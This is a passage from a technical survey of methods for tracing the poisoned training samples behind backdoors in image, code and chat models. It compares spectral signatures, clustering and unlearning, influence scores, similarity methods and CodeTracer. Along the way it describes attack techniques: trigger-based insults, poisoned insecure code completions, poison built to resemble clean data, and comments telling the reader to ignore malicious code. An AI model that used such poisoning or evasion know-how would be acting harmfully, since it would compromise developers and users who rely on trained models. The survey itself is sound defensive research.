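Another random split is unlikely to help, because only about one in 600 puts 150 or more poisoned samples into the same half. Testing smaller pieces doesn't help either. A tenth of the data has about 25 poisoned samples, too few to produce the backdoor, and removing that tenth leaves about 225, more than enough to produce it.

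### Tests with a threshold

Mathematicians call this kind of problem group testing. In the standard version, a laboratory mixes many people's blood, and the mixture tests positive if at least one person is infected. In 2006, the computer scientist Peter Damaschke introduced threshold group testing, in which a mixture tests positive only if it contains at least a certain number of positives. He showed that if the threshold is exact, a tester can still identify every positive. For a fixed threshold, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of positives, but only logarithmically with the number of items.

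The example shows how this is possible:

1. Put the 10,000 samples in any order. By repeated halving, find the shortest stretch from the beginning that produces the backdoor. This stretch contains exactly 150 poisoned samples, and its last sample is one of them. It will probably end near the 6,000th sample.
2. Leave out that last sample, so that the stretch is one poisoned sample short. Adding any group from the rest of the data now produces the backdoor if, and only if, the group contains poison. Ordinary halving can therefore find the poisoned samples in the rest of the data one after another.
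3. Put the last sample back, so that the stretch again has exactly 150. Removing any group from it now stops the backdoor if, and only if, the group contains poison. Halving finds these samples too.

The search takes at most about 3,400 training runs, whereas measuring every leave-one-out effect would take 10,001 and reveal nothing. Halving works because the defender has first brought the data to the threshold, where a single sample determines the result.

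Real backdoors rarely have such a sharp threshold. Damaschke allowed for a gap between a lower and an upper threshold, within which a test may give either answer, and showed that the size of the gap limits the number of misclassified items. On the invented success curve used earlier, the attack succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time with up to 105 poisoned samples and more than 95 per cent of the time with 195 or more. The gap is therefore 89 counts wide, so the guarantee could allow dozens of mistakes. Without the gap, each test would have to detect a change of 0.017 in the success rate, which could take thousands of training runs.

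### A direction that the poison shares

A defender can avoid most of this retraining if the poisoned samples have something in common that shows up inside a single trained model. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for it in the network's representations, the lists of numbers that a late layer computes for each input. For an image classifier, the method has five steps:

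1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. Collect the representations of all training samples with a given label, and subtract their average from each.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most.
4. Give each sample a score equal to the square of its position along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

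Here $R(x_i)$ is the representation of sample $x_i$, and $\bar{R}$ is the average representation for the label. Each sample gets its own score, but the scores depend on the group because the poisoned samples together determine the direction $v$. One poisoned sample among thousands would hardly affect $v$.

Tran and colleagues prove when this works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the samples with one label, and let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned samples. Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Then the scores separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if

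$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The $\varepsilon$ appears because the poison has to create more variation than the clean data already contain. The poison adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2$ along the line between the two averages. If that is small compared with $\sigma^2$, the direction of greatest variation will reflect some ordinary difference between clean samples, such as background colour.

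The formula describes idealised distributions. For a finite data set, Tran and colleagues replace the 6 with a 10 and require enough samples for the number of dimensions. The table gives the distance each version requires, in multiples of $\sigma$, for the same 250 poisoned samples.

| Samples with the label | Poisoned share | Distance, idealised | Distance, finite data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 11σ | 14σ |
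| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 155σ | 200σ |

With 200 times as much data, the same 250 poisoned samples must be about 14 times as far from the clean samples to meet the condition. At the distance that is enough among 5,000 samples, they would add a variance of only $0.03\sigma^2$ among a million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constants. But the dependence on $\varepsilon$ matters for attacks that need a near-constant number of samples, because the separation needed to guarantee their detection grows with the square root of the data set's size.

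The search is harder in language-model pretraining because the documents have no labels. A defender who cannot divide them into smaller groups some other way has to search them all at once.

### Spectral signatures in practice

Image classifiers often provide the necessary separation. A trigger alone can predict the attacker's label, so training leads the network to amplify its signal. When Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

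They tested the method on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 5,000 images for each of its ten labels. They ran eight attacks, each once with 250 and once with 500 added images that had a small coloured mark and a wrong label. With 250 poisoned images, one round of removal left none in four of the attacks and between 7 and 57 in the others. After retraining, the success rate of every attack was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

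The 57 images remained in the weakest of these attacks, which had succeeded only 74 per cent of the time. A trigger that the network has learned less well probably stands out less in its representations. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was 2 per cent, because 57 images were too few to restore it.

Tran and colleagues tested whether more varied clean data would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", and added poisoned images of cars to it. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

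However, the method identifies the poison much less precisely than these results suggest. The algorithm does not know which label the attacker chose, so it removes the same number of images from each label, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images. If that number is 250, it removes 3,750 images in total, of which at least 93 per cent are clean. Removing them hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 92 and 93 per cent, but a defender who used them to find out who supplied the poison would mostly suspect innocent people.

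Attackers can also make poisoned samples resemble clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the attacker's class and have representations close to theirs. The researchers made detection easier by specifying which class contained the 100 poisoned images, then used spectral signatures to flag 135 suspects. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have been closer to the average than a typical clean image.

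Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, show how hard it is to separate poisoned images from clean ones individually. On traffic signs with hidden triggers, even a linear classifier trained with labels showing which samples were poisoned could tell clean from poisoned representations only 68 to 77 per cent of the time. They argue that the two groups still lie in different linear subspaces, which are flat slices of the space of representations. Their method weights all the samples jointly so that the weighted samples line up as well as possible, which tends to give samples in the same subspace similar weights. They report identifying 95 per cent of poisoned samples.

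Researchers have also used spectral signatures for models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks that always succeeded with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. If 1 per cent of the examined group were poisoned, the idealised condition would require a distance of about 24σ.

### A backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Spectral signatures miss some backdoors. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no statistic can find every backdoor unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

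They argue from examples rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct and the images looked plausible, but models trained on them tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat. A data set in which many cats happened to wear hats would have the same effect, so a detector that used only the data would have to flag both data sets or neither.

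A feature can have the same effect as a trigger even if no attacker planted it. Models trained on the original ImageNet can mistake other objects for a tennis ball if someone adds a small picture of one to the image. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures in CIFAR-10 made models more likely to classify them as deer.

Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Spectral signatures rely on poisoned and clean samples having separate representations. Some other defences rely on the trigger being small, so a large trigger such as a hat violates their assumption. Others rely on poisoned samples not improving the model's performance on clean ones, which may be false if the poisoned samples are correctly labelled.

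The argument applies most strongly to a defender who has only the training data. A defender who also has a user's report of bad behaviour knows that someone considers that particular behaviour wrong, which the data alone don't show. Honest data could still have caused the behaviour, but the defender no longer has to decide whether every hat in the training data is suspicious.

### Samples that support each other

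Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the *strongest* feature in the data. They define a feature as anything that is either present in an input or absent, such as a hat or a trigger. Let $g(k)$ be the average output of models on inputs with the feature when exactly $k$ training samples contain it. The output is a margin, the score for the input's label minus the highest score for any other label. For a poisoned image, this is the label that the attacker gave it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more sample:

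$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A successful backdoor must have a high strength at some number of poisoned samples, because the output is low without poison and high with all of it. In a first experiment, the researchers put a small red square on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The average output on the poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in the training set, while the output on clean images did not change.

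The defender doesn't know which feature is the trigger, so the method has to compare all features at once. It starts by estimating how much each training sample affects the output on every other sample. For each sample $i$, it fits a linear formula across all 100,000 models that predicts a model's output on $i$ from which samples were in its training set. The weight $W_{ij}$ is the estimated effect on $i$ of including sample $j$.

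The method then searches for a set of samples that strongly support one another. For a set $S$ of $p$ samples out of $n$, it tries to maximise

$$\sum_{i \in S} \left( \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j \in S} W_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j \notin S} W_{ij} \right)$$

The expression compares how much the samples in the set support each other with how much the rest of the training data supports them. Poisoned samples should score well because each one trains the model to link the trigger to the label, and the others depend on that link.

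An invented example shows why the size of the set matters. Suppose three poisoned samples each raise the output on the other two by 2, two near-identical clean photographs each raise the output on the other by 5, and all other effects are zero. Among sets of three, the poisoned samples have the largest total support, 12, compared with 10 for any set that includes both photographs. Among pairs, the photographs have the largest total support, 10, compared with 4 for any two poisoned samples.

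The defender doesn't know how large the poisoned set is, and finding the best set of even one size is NP-hard. A commercial solver took several days on a single problem. Khaddaj and colleagues use a local search instead. It starts with a random set of a given size and repeatedly swaps one member for one outsider. Each time it makes the swap that improves the total most, and it stops when no swap helps. Swapping lets it drop an early choice, which greedy search can't do. They run the search 1,000 times for each of several sizes and score each sample by how often it appears in the final sets, giving more weight to smaller sets. They then remove the samples with the highest scores.

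The best set of the right size provably consists of exactly the poisoned samples if the backdoor is stronger than any other feature by a sufficient margin. The local search has no such guarantee, because it may not find the best set.

They tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5 to 10 per cent of the data poisoned. In the first, an undefended model labelled only 20 per cent of images with the trigger correctly. After the method removed a tenth of the data, a retrained model labelled 85 per cent of them correctly, the same as for clean images. Across all eight experiments, retrained models labelled at least 83 per cent of images with the trigger correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

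Spectral signatures, which Khaddaj and colleagues reimplemented, did about as well as the new method on two of the attacks but left the model at 31 per cent or below on three others. An earlier defence by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned samples do not help with clean ones, did slightly better than the new method on the first six attacks but worse on the last two (82 and 71 per cent), where the attacker had left all the labels correct.

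### The subsets must be close to the critical number

The argument for a strong backdoor shows only that the strength must be high at some number of poisoned samples, but the method requires it to be high at the numbers found in the random subsets. If the subsets have far too much or too little poison, one more poisoned sample makes no difference, and the weights are close to zero.

In the halving example, suppose the defender trains many models on random subsets of the 10,000 samples and records whether each model has the backdoor. The last column of the table compares subsets with and without one particular poisoned sample.

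| Share of the data in each subset | Average poison count | Subsets that produce the backdoor | Difference made by one poisoned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75 | None | None |
| 50% | 125 | 0.09% | 0.04 points |
| 55% | 137.5 | 6% | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 150 | 53% | 5.2 points |
| 70% | 175 | 99.98% | 0.01 points |
| 90% | 225 | All | None |

If each subset held 60 per cent of the data, the defender would need about 6,000 models for the effect of a poisoned sample to be four times its standard error. At 50 per cent, the defender would need roughly 400,000. Using a graded output, such as the margin, widens the useful range.

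This happened in one of the eight experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues. The attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, or about 2,500 images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250, enough that the output no longer changed with the number of poisoned images. To check their assumption, the researchers used the true list of poisoned images to measure how well the estimated strength separated them from the clean ones. The score was 60.9, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When they trained new models on 30 per cent of the data, with about 750 poisoned images each, the score rose to 99.3.

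The poison rate alone does not determine the right share. Another attack with 5 per cent poison already scored 97.7 with random halves, so its output was still changing at about 1,250 poisoned images. The local search, which runs without information about which images are poisoned, scored lower, between 74 and 96 across the eight attacks.

Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they had planted the poison themselves. A defender with a report of the bad behaviour could find a suitable share of the training data to sample without knowing any of the poisoned samples. The defender would train models on random subsets of several sizes, test the reported input on each model, and choose the size at which the behaviour appears about half the time.

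At that size, the defender may be able to rank individual samples instead of searching for a set. The last column of the table gives each sample a score, which is similar to the Banzhaf value but computed only from subsets near the threshold. Ranking the samples by this score would find the poison in this example, because every poisoned sample has the same effect and clean samples have almost none.

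The main obstacle is the number of training runs. A research group can train 100,000 small image networks, but nobody could pretrain a large language model that many times.

### Clustering the samples and removing a cluster

Another way around the threshold is to remove sets that already contain most of the poison. In Poison Forensics, which Shan and colleagues published in 2022, the investigator starts from one input on which the attack succeeded. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe how it proceeds:

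1. Treat all training samples as suspects, and group them into clusters according to their gradients.
2. Take a cluster and adjust the model so that it approximately "unlearns" those samples, without retraining from scratch.
3. Check the model on the reported input. If its behaviour hasn't changed, clear the whole cluster.
4. Cluster the remaining suspects again and repeat until no more clusters can be cleared.

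Ruling out clean samples in bulk is much faster than testing samples one at a time. But the removal test in step 3 can miss poisoned clusters when the data contains more poisoned samples than the attack needs. In the halving example, removing a cluster stops the attack only if it contains at least 101 of the 250 poisoned samples. If the clustering spreads the poison evenly over five clusters, removing any one of them leaves 200 poisoned samples and a working backdoor, so an investigator who looked only at the model's final answer would wrongly rule out all five.

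Keeping cleared clusters out of later tests would help. The investigator would leave out the first cluster of 50 and remove another, leaving 150 poisoned samples, just enough for the backdoor to work. Removing any of the other three clusters would then stop the attack. This procedure identifies 150 poisoned samples, one of the smallest sets that can produce the backdoor, but misses the 100 extra samples the attacker planted.

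Rose and colleagues studied the same weakness in models that several organisations train together without sharing their data. An existing method, Camel, unlearns each organisation's data in turn and checks whether the error disappears. It works well with one malicious contributor, but less well when the attacker spreads the poison over several. Rose and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting, removing one contributor's data and retraining exactly "fails catastrophically" if just two contributors hold copies of the same poison, because the remaining copy still causes the error.

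They also found that the approximate unlearning in Poison Forensics and Camel differs considerably from real retraining, and that an attacker can exploit the difference. The difference may sometimes help the defender, since pushing the model away from the attacker's label could weaken a backdoor that retraining would preserve. The test would then be weaker evidence of what the removed samples had caused.

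UTrace scores a contributor's samples by comparing their gradients with the gradient of the reported error, then combines the scores of the most relevant samples. It does not remove any data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) can also start from a single affected input, and uses influence functions to trace the poison.

### Tracing backdoored code completions

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) tested and compared several of these ideas on CodeGen, a language model that suggests the next lines of a program. The attacker wants CodeGen to suggest insecure code. In one case, the code renders a web template without making the input safe. In another, it turns off the check that a website is genuine, and in a third, it opens a program to connections from any network.

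The researchers fine-tuned the model on 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, only 20 poisoned ones. One of the eight attacks, TrojanPuzzle, used 140 because it makes seven variants of each poisoned file. The other seven had success rates between 35 and 89 per cent. The investigator has the training files and a report of an insecure completion, but no stored gradients and no knowledge of the attack.

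Gao and colleagues compared their method, CodeTracer, with ten others. For five of the methods, the table shows the share of poison missed, averaged over all 24 combinations of attack and type of insecure code.

| Method | What it examines | Poisoned files missed | Range | Clean files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | All candidate files together | 94% | 86–100% | 3–29 |
| Binary Search | Random halves of the candidates | 89% | 72–100% | 5–63 |
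| Context-Cite | Random subsets, then a score for each file | 84% | 58–99% | 16–87 |
| Poison Forensics | Clusters | 66% | 17–89% | 68–330 |
| CodeTracer | One file at a time | 1% | 0–3% | 25–72 |

Binary Search uses a separate language model to judge whether any file in a random half of the candidates could be responsible, then discards that half or divides it further. It does not retrain the code model, so its failure here has nothing to do with a critical number. Mistakes add up quickly because narrowing 80,000 files down to one takes about 17 divisions. If the judge recognised a half containing poison 90 per cent of the time, a poisoned file would survive all 17 divisions only about 17 per cent of the time.

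Poison Forensics did better, but still poorly. In its best case, it found 83 per cent of the poisoned files but also flagged 217 clean ones, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged files were poisoned. Gao and colleagues explain that the attackers had written the poisoned code to look harmless, so it did not form a cluster of its own.

The low poison rate may also be part of the reason. Twenty files among 80,020 are 0.025 per cent, the same share as 250 samples among a million, for which the spectral condition requires a distance of 155σ. Gao and colleagues also applied two standard clustering methods to the model's representations for the template attacks. K-means missed 67 to 91 per cent of the poison, and spectral clustering (a different technique from spectral signatures) missed 55 to 91 per cent.

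Attacks often still worked when only part of the poison was found. When the attacks targeted the website check, removing the files that Poison Forensics had flagged left success rates of 23 to 73 per cent. After the files that CodeTracer had flagged were removed, no attack succeeded more than 3 per cent of the time. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) makes the more general point that even full retraining fails if the new model relearns the trigger from undetected poison.

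CodeTracer does this without comparing sets. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the insecure completion and writes a "fingerprint" that describes the unsafe behaviour and the ways an attacker might disguise it. A separate program splits every training file into functions and finds the 500 files with a function most similar to the insecure code. The language model then checks whether each of these files shows the behaviour in the fingerprint. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

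The method also worked when the researchers increased the number of clean files to 8 million, and when the attacker padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code or used comments to tell the reader to ignore them. In another test, the attacker spread the insecure code over several functions that were each harmless alone, and CodeTracer missed only 2 per cent of the poison.

CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the bad output and doesn't test what would happen if a file were removed, so redundant copies don't hide the poison. Each poisoned file contains the insecure code whether the attacker planted 20 copies or 200. But a file can resemble the output without having caused it. In one typical case, CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files along with the 20 poisoned ones.

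A training sample's resemblance to the model's harmful output is a good clue only when the poison contains the behaviour the attacker wants. In the "Sure" attack by Tan and colleagues, none of the poisoned answers contained harmful text. An investigator searching for text like the harmful output would have no reason to suspect a sample whose answer was a single harmless word.

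## When scores for single samples are enough

CodeTracer judged training files one at a time and missed only about 1 per cent of the poison. That is surprising if one accepts a line of reasoning that the critical number seems to support:

1. The attack needs many poisoned samples.
2. Removing any one of them therefore changes almost nothing.
3. So no score for single samples can find them.
4. So the defender must search for whole sets.

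### Where the argument breaks

The first step is true of most backdoors, but not of every poisoning attack. The second is true when the attacker has planted clearly more samples than the critical number, as a cautious attacker would. But the third does not follow from the first two.

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example with 250 poisoned samples, removing one lowers the attack's success by 0.00009, while removing a clean sample changes nothing. Exact measurements would put all 250 poisoned samples at the top of the list. Retraining can't measure so small an effect, because results vary much more than that between training runs. An influence function avoids that noise, and its estimates can be far too small but still in nearly the right order, as Koh and colleagues found for linear models.

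Other scores do not measure removal at all. The simplest is similarity between a training sample and the input on which the attack worked. In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues work out what such a score does measure. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that a model computes for an input $x$, and suppose its output is a weighted sum of them. One small training step that raises the output on a training input $x$, whatever its label, changes the output on the reported input $q$ by

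$$\eta\,\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Similarity is therefore the effect of one small extra push from a sample, with all the other data left in place. If the features stay fixed, each of 250 identical poisoned samples gets the same score that it would get alone. As with CodeTracer, redundancy does not hide them.

The fourth step also has a gap. Even if scores for single samples fail, a search for sets may fail too, because the most influential set can contain clean samples.

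Whether a score other than the measured leave-one-out effect ranks the poison first is a question for experiments.

### Poison that the model has learned too well

The standard influence scores do badly in many of these experiments for a reason missing from the argument. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) ran a test that should have been easy, training 30 image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These classifiers always labelled new zeros "aeroplane", whereas classifiers trained without the 150 zeros labelled new ones more or less at random. The 150 zeros therefore had to be responsible, but influence functions gave their highest scores to photographs of frogs.

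The trouble lies in the gradients. If $a$ is the model's output, the chain rule splits the gradient of a sample's loss into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

With the usual two-class loss, the size of the first factor is the $1-p$ from the trigger-weight example, which shrinks as the model's confidence in the sample's label grows. The zeros look nothing like the photographs, and training on any of the 150 helps the model fit the others, so the classifiers soon fitted them almost perfectly. The zeros' typical loss fell several orders of magnitude below the photographs', and their gradients shrank with it. Each zero got a low score partly because training on the other 149 had already led the model to predict its label.

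Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Suppose the model gives a poisoned sample's label a probability of 0.999 and a clean sample's label 0.9. If nothing else affects the lengths of their gradients, the lengths are 0.001 and 0.1. Suppose also that the poisoned gradient points almost the same way as the gradient of the reported error, with a cosine of 0.9, while the clean one has a cosine of only 0.05. The ordinary score multiplies length by cosine, which gives 0.0009 for the poisoned sample and 0.005 for the clean one, so the clean sample ranks first. Dividing by the length leaves scores of 0.9 and 0.05, so the poisoned sample ranks first.

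Their best version, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), adds up the cosines over checkpoints saved during training:

$$\text{GAS}(z,\hat z) = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\cos\!\left(\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta^{(t)}),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(\hat z,\theta^{(t)})\right)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the reported input with the label the model gave it, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $b$ is the batch size. Checkpoints help because the poison must push the model towards the attacker's label at some point in training, even if it has stopped doing so by the end. GAS no longer estimates the effect of removing a sample, since a sample with almost no gradient can score as high as one that still moves the model.

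Hammoudeh and Lowd used GAS against four published attacks:

| Attack | Poison in the training data | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech recognition | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in photographs | 150 of 10,000 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text attack on chosen inputs | 50 of 67,399 | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photograph attack on one input | 50 of 25,000 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

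In the text attack, 0.02 per cent of the clean data is about 13 samples, so roughly four in five of the removed samples were poisoned.

The procedure removes the highest-scoring samples, retrains the model and rescores the remaining samples, repeating these steps until the model labels the reported input correctly. The repeated rescoring resembles greedy search. Because the procedure stops only once the attack on that input fails, other triggered inputs are a better check. The attack's success rate on those inputs fell from 100 to 4.7 per cent for the speech backdoor and from 90.5 to 11.9 per cent for the photographs.

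Hammoudeh and Lowd expect GAS to have trouble if the attacker needs very few samples, poison makes up about 10 per cent of the data, or the poison looks no more influential than clean data. They tested the last case by letting the attacker optimise the poisoned photographs to lower their GAS scores. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when all the poison ranks above all the clean data, fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

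### Similarity in language models

Comparing gradients by direction is not always enough. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same group as the similarity analysis, fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 instructions each. In 5 per cent of the samples, the letters "TY" came before the instruction and the answer contained an insult. The trained models included an insult in their answers to at least 99 per cent of new instructions with this trigger. For each such answer, the researchers ranked the training samples and counted how many of the top 250 were poisoned.

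Seven gradient-based scores got 4 to 8 per cent right, when guessing would get 5 per cent. One of them, LESS, already compares gradients by their cosine. The researchers' own method, RepT, got 99.7 to 99.9 per cent right.

RepT builds a signature for each sample from one layer of the network. The signature joins the representation of the prompt's last token to the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation of the answer's first token. The first part summarises the request, and the second shows how the representation must change for the model to begin that answer. A training sample's score is the cosine between its signature and that of the reported example.

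This test suits similarity very well because the poisoned samples shared two letters and an insult, and ordinary instructions hardly ever contain either. Gradient methods also did better on a different task, in which 100 of 1,000 training answers wrongly named sodium instead of silver. On that task, ordinary influence functions got 76 to 98 per cent of their top ten right, depending on the model, but only 35 to 43 per cent of their top 100. RepT got at least 94 per cent of its top 100 right.

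### Does scoring sets jointly find more?

An experiment from April 2026 seems at first to favour set-level search. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set $S$ by how much less certain a model would be about the reported input without it:

$$I(S) = \mathcal{H}(f_* \mid D \setminus S) - \mathcal{H}(f_* \mid D)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $f_*$ is the output on the reported input. This quantity is called information loss. To compute it, the network is replaced with a Gaussian process, a simpler statistical model whose uncertainty has an exact formula. The set is then built greedily.

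They poisoned 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, using 50 images for each of ten triggers. For each test image with a trigger, a method had to find the 50 training images with the same trigger.

| Method | Scores samples | Share of the 50 found |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | Jointly | 100% |
| Information gain | Jointly | 97.4% |
| Similarity of late-layer features | Singly | 98.5% |
| Influence function with approximate curvature | Singly | 5.8% |
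| Product of gradients at the final model | Singly | 1.0% |
| Random choice | – | 1.1% |

Plain similarity scores each image separately, yet it beat the influence function by a large margin, as information loss did. On average, similarity missed less than one image in 50. Information gain, which measures how much certainty a set would add if the model trained on that set alone, scores sets jointly and did slightly worse than similarity.

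The gap more likely comes from the kind of features used. Information loss uses gradients of the model's output instead of its loss, so it omits the factor that shrinks when the model fits poisoned samples well. Feature similarity also omits this factor.

Tailor and colleagues also prove that their joint score can reduce to a sum of single scores. The Gaussian process has a setting $\sigma^2$ for the noise in each observation, and when it is large,

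$$I(S) \approx \frac{1}{2\,k_{**}\,\sigma^2}\sum_{i \in S} k(x_i, x_*)^2$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs and $k_{**}$ that of the reported input with itself. The best set is then simply the samples with the highest squared similarity.

Suppose 50 identical poisoned samples are the only evidence about a trigger, and the variance of the output would be 1 without them. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, removing one sample raises the entropy by 0.0099, and removing all 50 raises it by 1.97, about four times the sum of the single effects. With $\sigma^2 = 1{,}000$, the group effect is 2 per cent larger than that sum. In both cases, a clean sample with no information about the trigger scores zero, so ranking samples by their individual scores would find all 50 poisoned ones, and a strong interaction does not by itself make a set-level search necessary.

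The researchers tuned $\sigma^2$ on separate data. The reported backdoor results do not isolate the value of joint scoring, because they include no comparison between the 50 images chosen together and the 50 that score highest individually on the same measure.

Joint scoring helped more clearly in selecting small training sets. A model trained on 500 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 30.8 per cent for random images and 23.2 per cent for those with the highest influence scores, although much of the influence method's shortfall came from choosing too many images from some classes. Avoiding near-duplicates helps when selecting training data, as it did for Heo and colleagues, but a defender looking for poison needs to find them.

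### Measuring the right behaviour

Similarity can also lead a defender to harmless samples that contain the trigger. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on school science questions with answer choices and explanations. The poisoned examples taught the model a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in one kind of context, while other examples had the same trigger in a different context with the correct answer. The attack succeeded 80.9 per cent of the time.

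Representation similarity achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.49, compared with about 0.1 for a random ranking. The result varied widely between three training runs. The method also flagged 21 per cent of the harmless trigger examples, about twice as many as expected by chance.

TracIn did much better, but only when the researchers measured the right quantity. It multiplies gradients at saved checkpoints, much like GAS, but keeps their lengths. They changed only what it measured about the reported answer:

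| Quantity measured | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Raw score of the answer token | 0.87 |
| Its lead over the strongest other choice | 0.78 |
| Average loss over the whole response | 0.48 |
| Average loss over the explanation | 0.10 |

The attack changes the answer, which is one token in a long response, so averaging over the response dilutes the signal. Scoring only the explanation is no better than guessing. With the answer's raw score, TracIn flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless trigger examples. Removing the highest-ranked tenth of examples lowered the attack's success rate to about 5 per cent and barely changed clean accuracy.

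The best quantity depends on the attack. When explanations were corrupted instead of answers, a simpler score that compares gradients at a single model, instead of along the training path, did better with the explanation's loss (0.60) than with the answer's lead (0.24). The right quantity isn't enough by itself, since the same gradient score reached only 0.22 on the backdoor with the answer's raw score. A failed search with one score and one loss is therefore weak evidence that scores for single samples can't find the poison.

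### From two confirmed samples to the rest

A defender who has already confirmed a few poisoned and clean samples can use the clean ones to keep harmless look-alikes off the list. *SAGE*, published in October 2026, scores each remaining image $i$ by

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The sum runs over the confirmed samples, with $g_j$ equal to 1 for poisoned samples and 0 for clean ones. The similarity between images $i$ and $j$ is $s_{ij}$, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the most similar samples get. The defender removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

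The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used 20 confirmed clean images and 2 poisoned ones. With $\tau = 13$, an image whose similarity is 0.9 to both poisoned images and 0.6 to all the clean ones scores 0.83. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 0.09. The features come from a network trained on a different photo collection, so the score doesn't depend on the attacked model or on any estimate of the effect of removing samples.

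The method found, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in each of three kinds of targeted attack. After removal, no attack succeeded more than 5 per cent of the time, but between 35 and 51 per cent of the removed images were clean. The method worked less well against four backdoors, whose success rates fell from 90 per cent or more to between 13 and 46 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it found about half of 250 poisoned images.

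The first two confirmed samples may be hard to get. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, a person has to inspect about 200 to find two, and in a study that *SAGE* cites, professional inspectors missed over 86 per cent of poison of this kind. A weak influence score might be enough to find the first two. The influence function that Tailor and colleagues tested found about three of the 50 poisoned images and often ranked one near the top of its list. An expert could confirm those and use them to find the rest, although neither paper tested the two methods together.

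### One poisoned document in 600,000

In all these tests, poison made up a far larger share of the training data than in the largest pretraining experiment, where it was 0.00016 per cent of the tokens. The text attack that GAS traced came closest, at more than 400 times that rate. Tailor and colleagues and *SAGE* used about 6,000 times the pretraining rate, and RepT about 30,000 times.

The absolute numbers of poisoned samples are more alike, with between 50 and 500 in most of the tests and 250 in the pretraining experiment. The main difference for a single score is the number of clean samples that could outrank the poison by chance. The largest pretraining set had about 155 million clean documents, if they were about as long as the poisoned ones.

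RepT's top 250 contained, on average, less than one of the 4,750 clean samples. If clean documents passed the same cut-off at the same rate, between 8,000 and 24,000 of the 155 million would pass, along with nearly all the poisoned ones. Only 1 to 3 per cent of the flagged documents would be poisoned, which is far too few to justify deleting them all without further checks, but the list would be short enough for a language model to read or for a slower set-level method to search.

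A stricter cut-off may also work. Suppose the clean scores follow a bell curve, as Hammoudeh and Lowd found GAS scores roughly do. For only one clean sample on average to score above the cut-off, it must lie 3.5 standard deviations above the mean for 4,750 clean samples and 5.7 for 155 million. The separation a single score needs therefore grows slowly with the number of samples, whereas the separation required by the spectral condition grows with the square root of that number. Real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve, which would make poisoned samples harder to separate.

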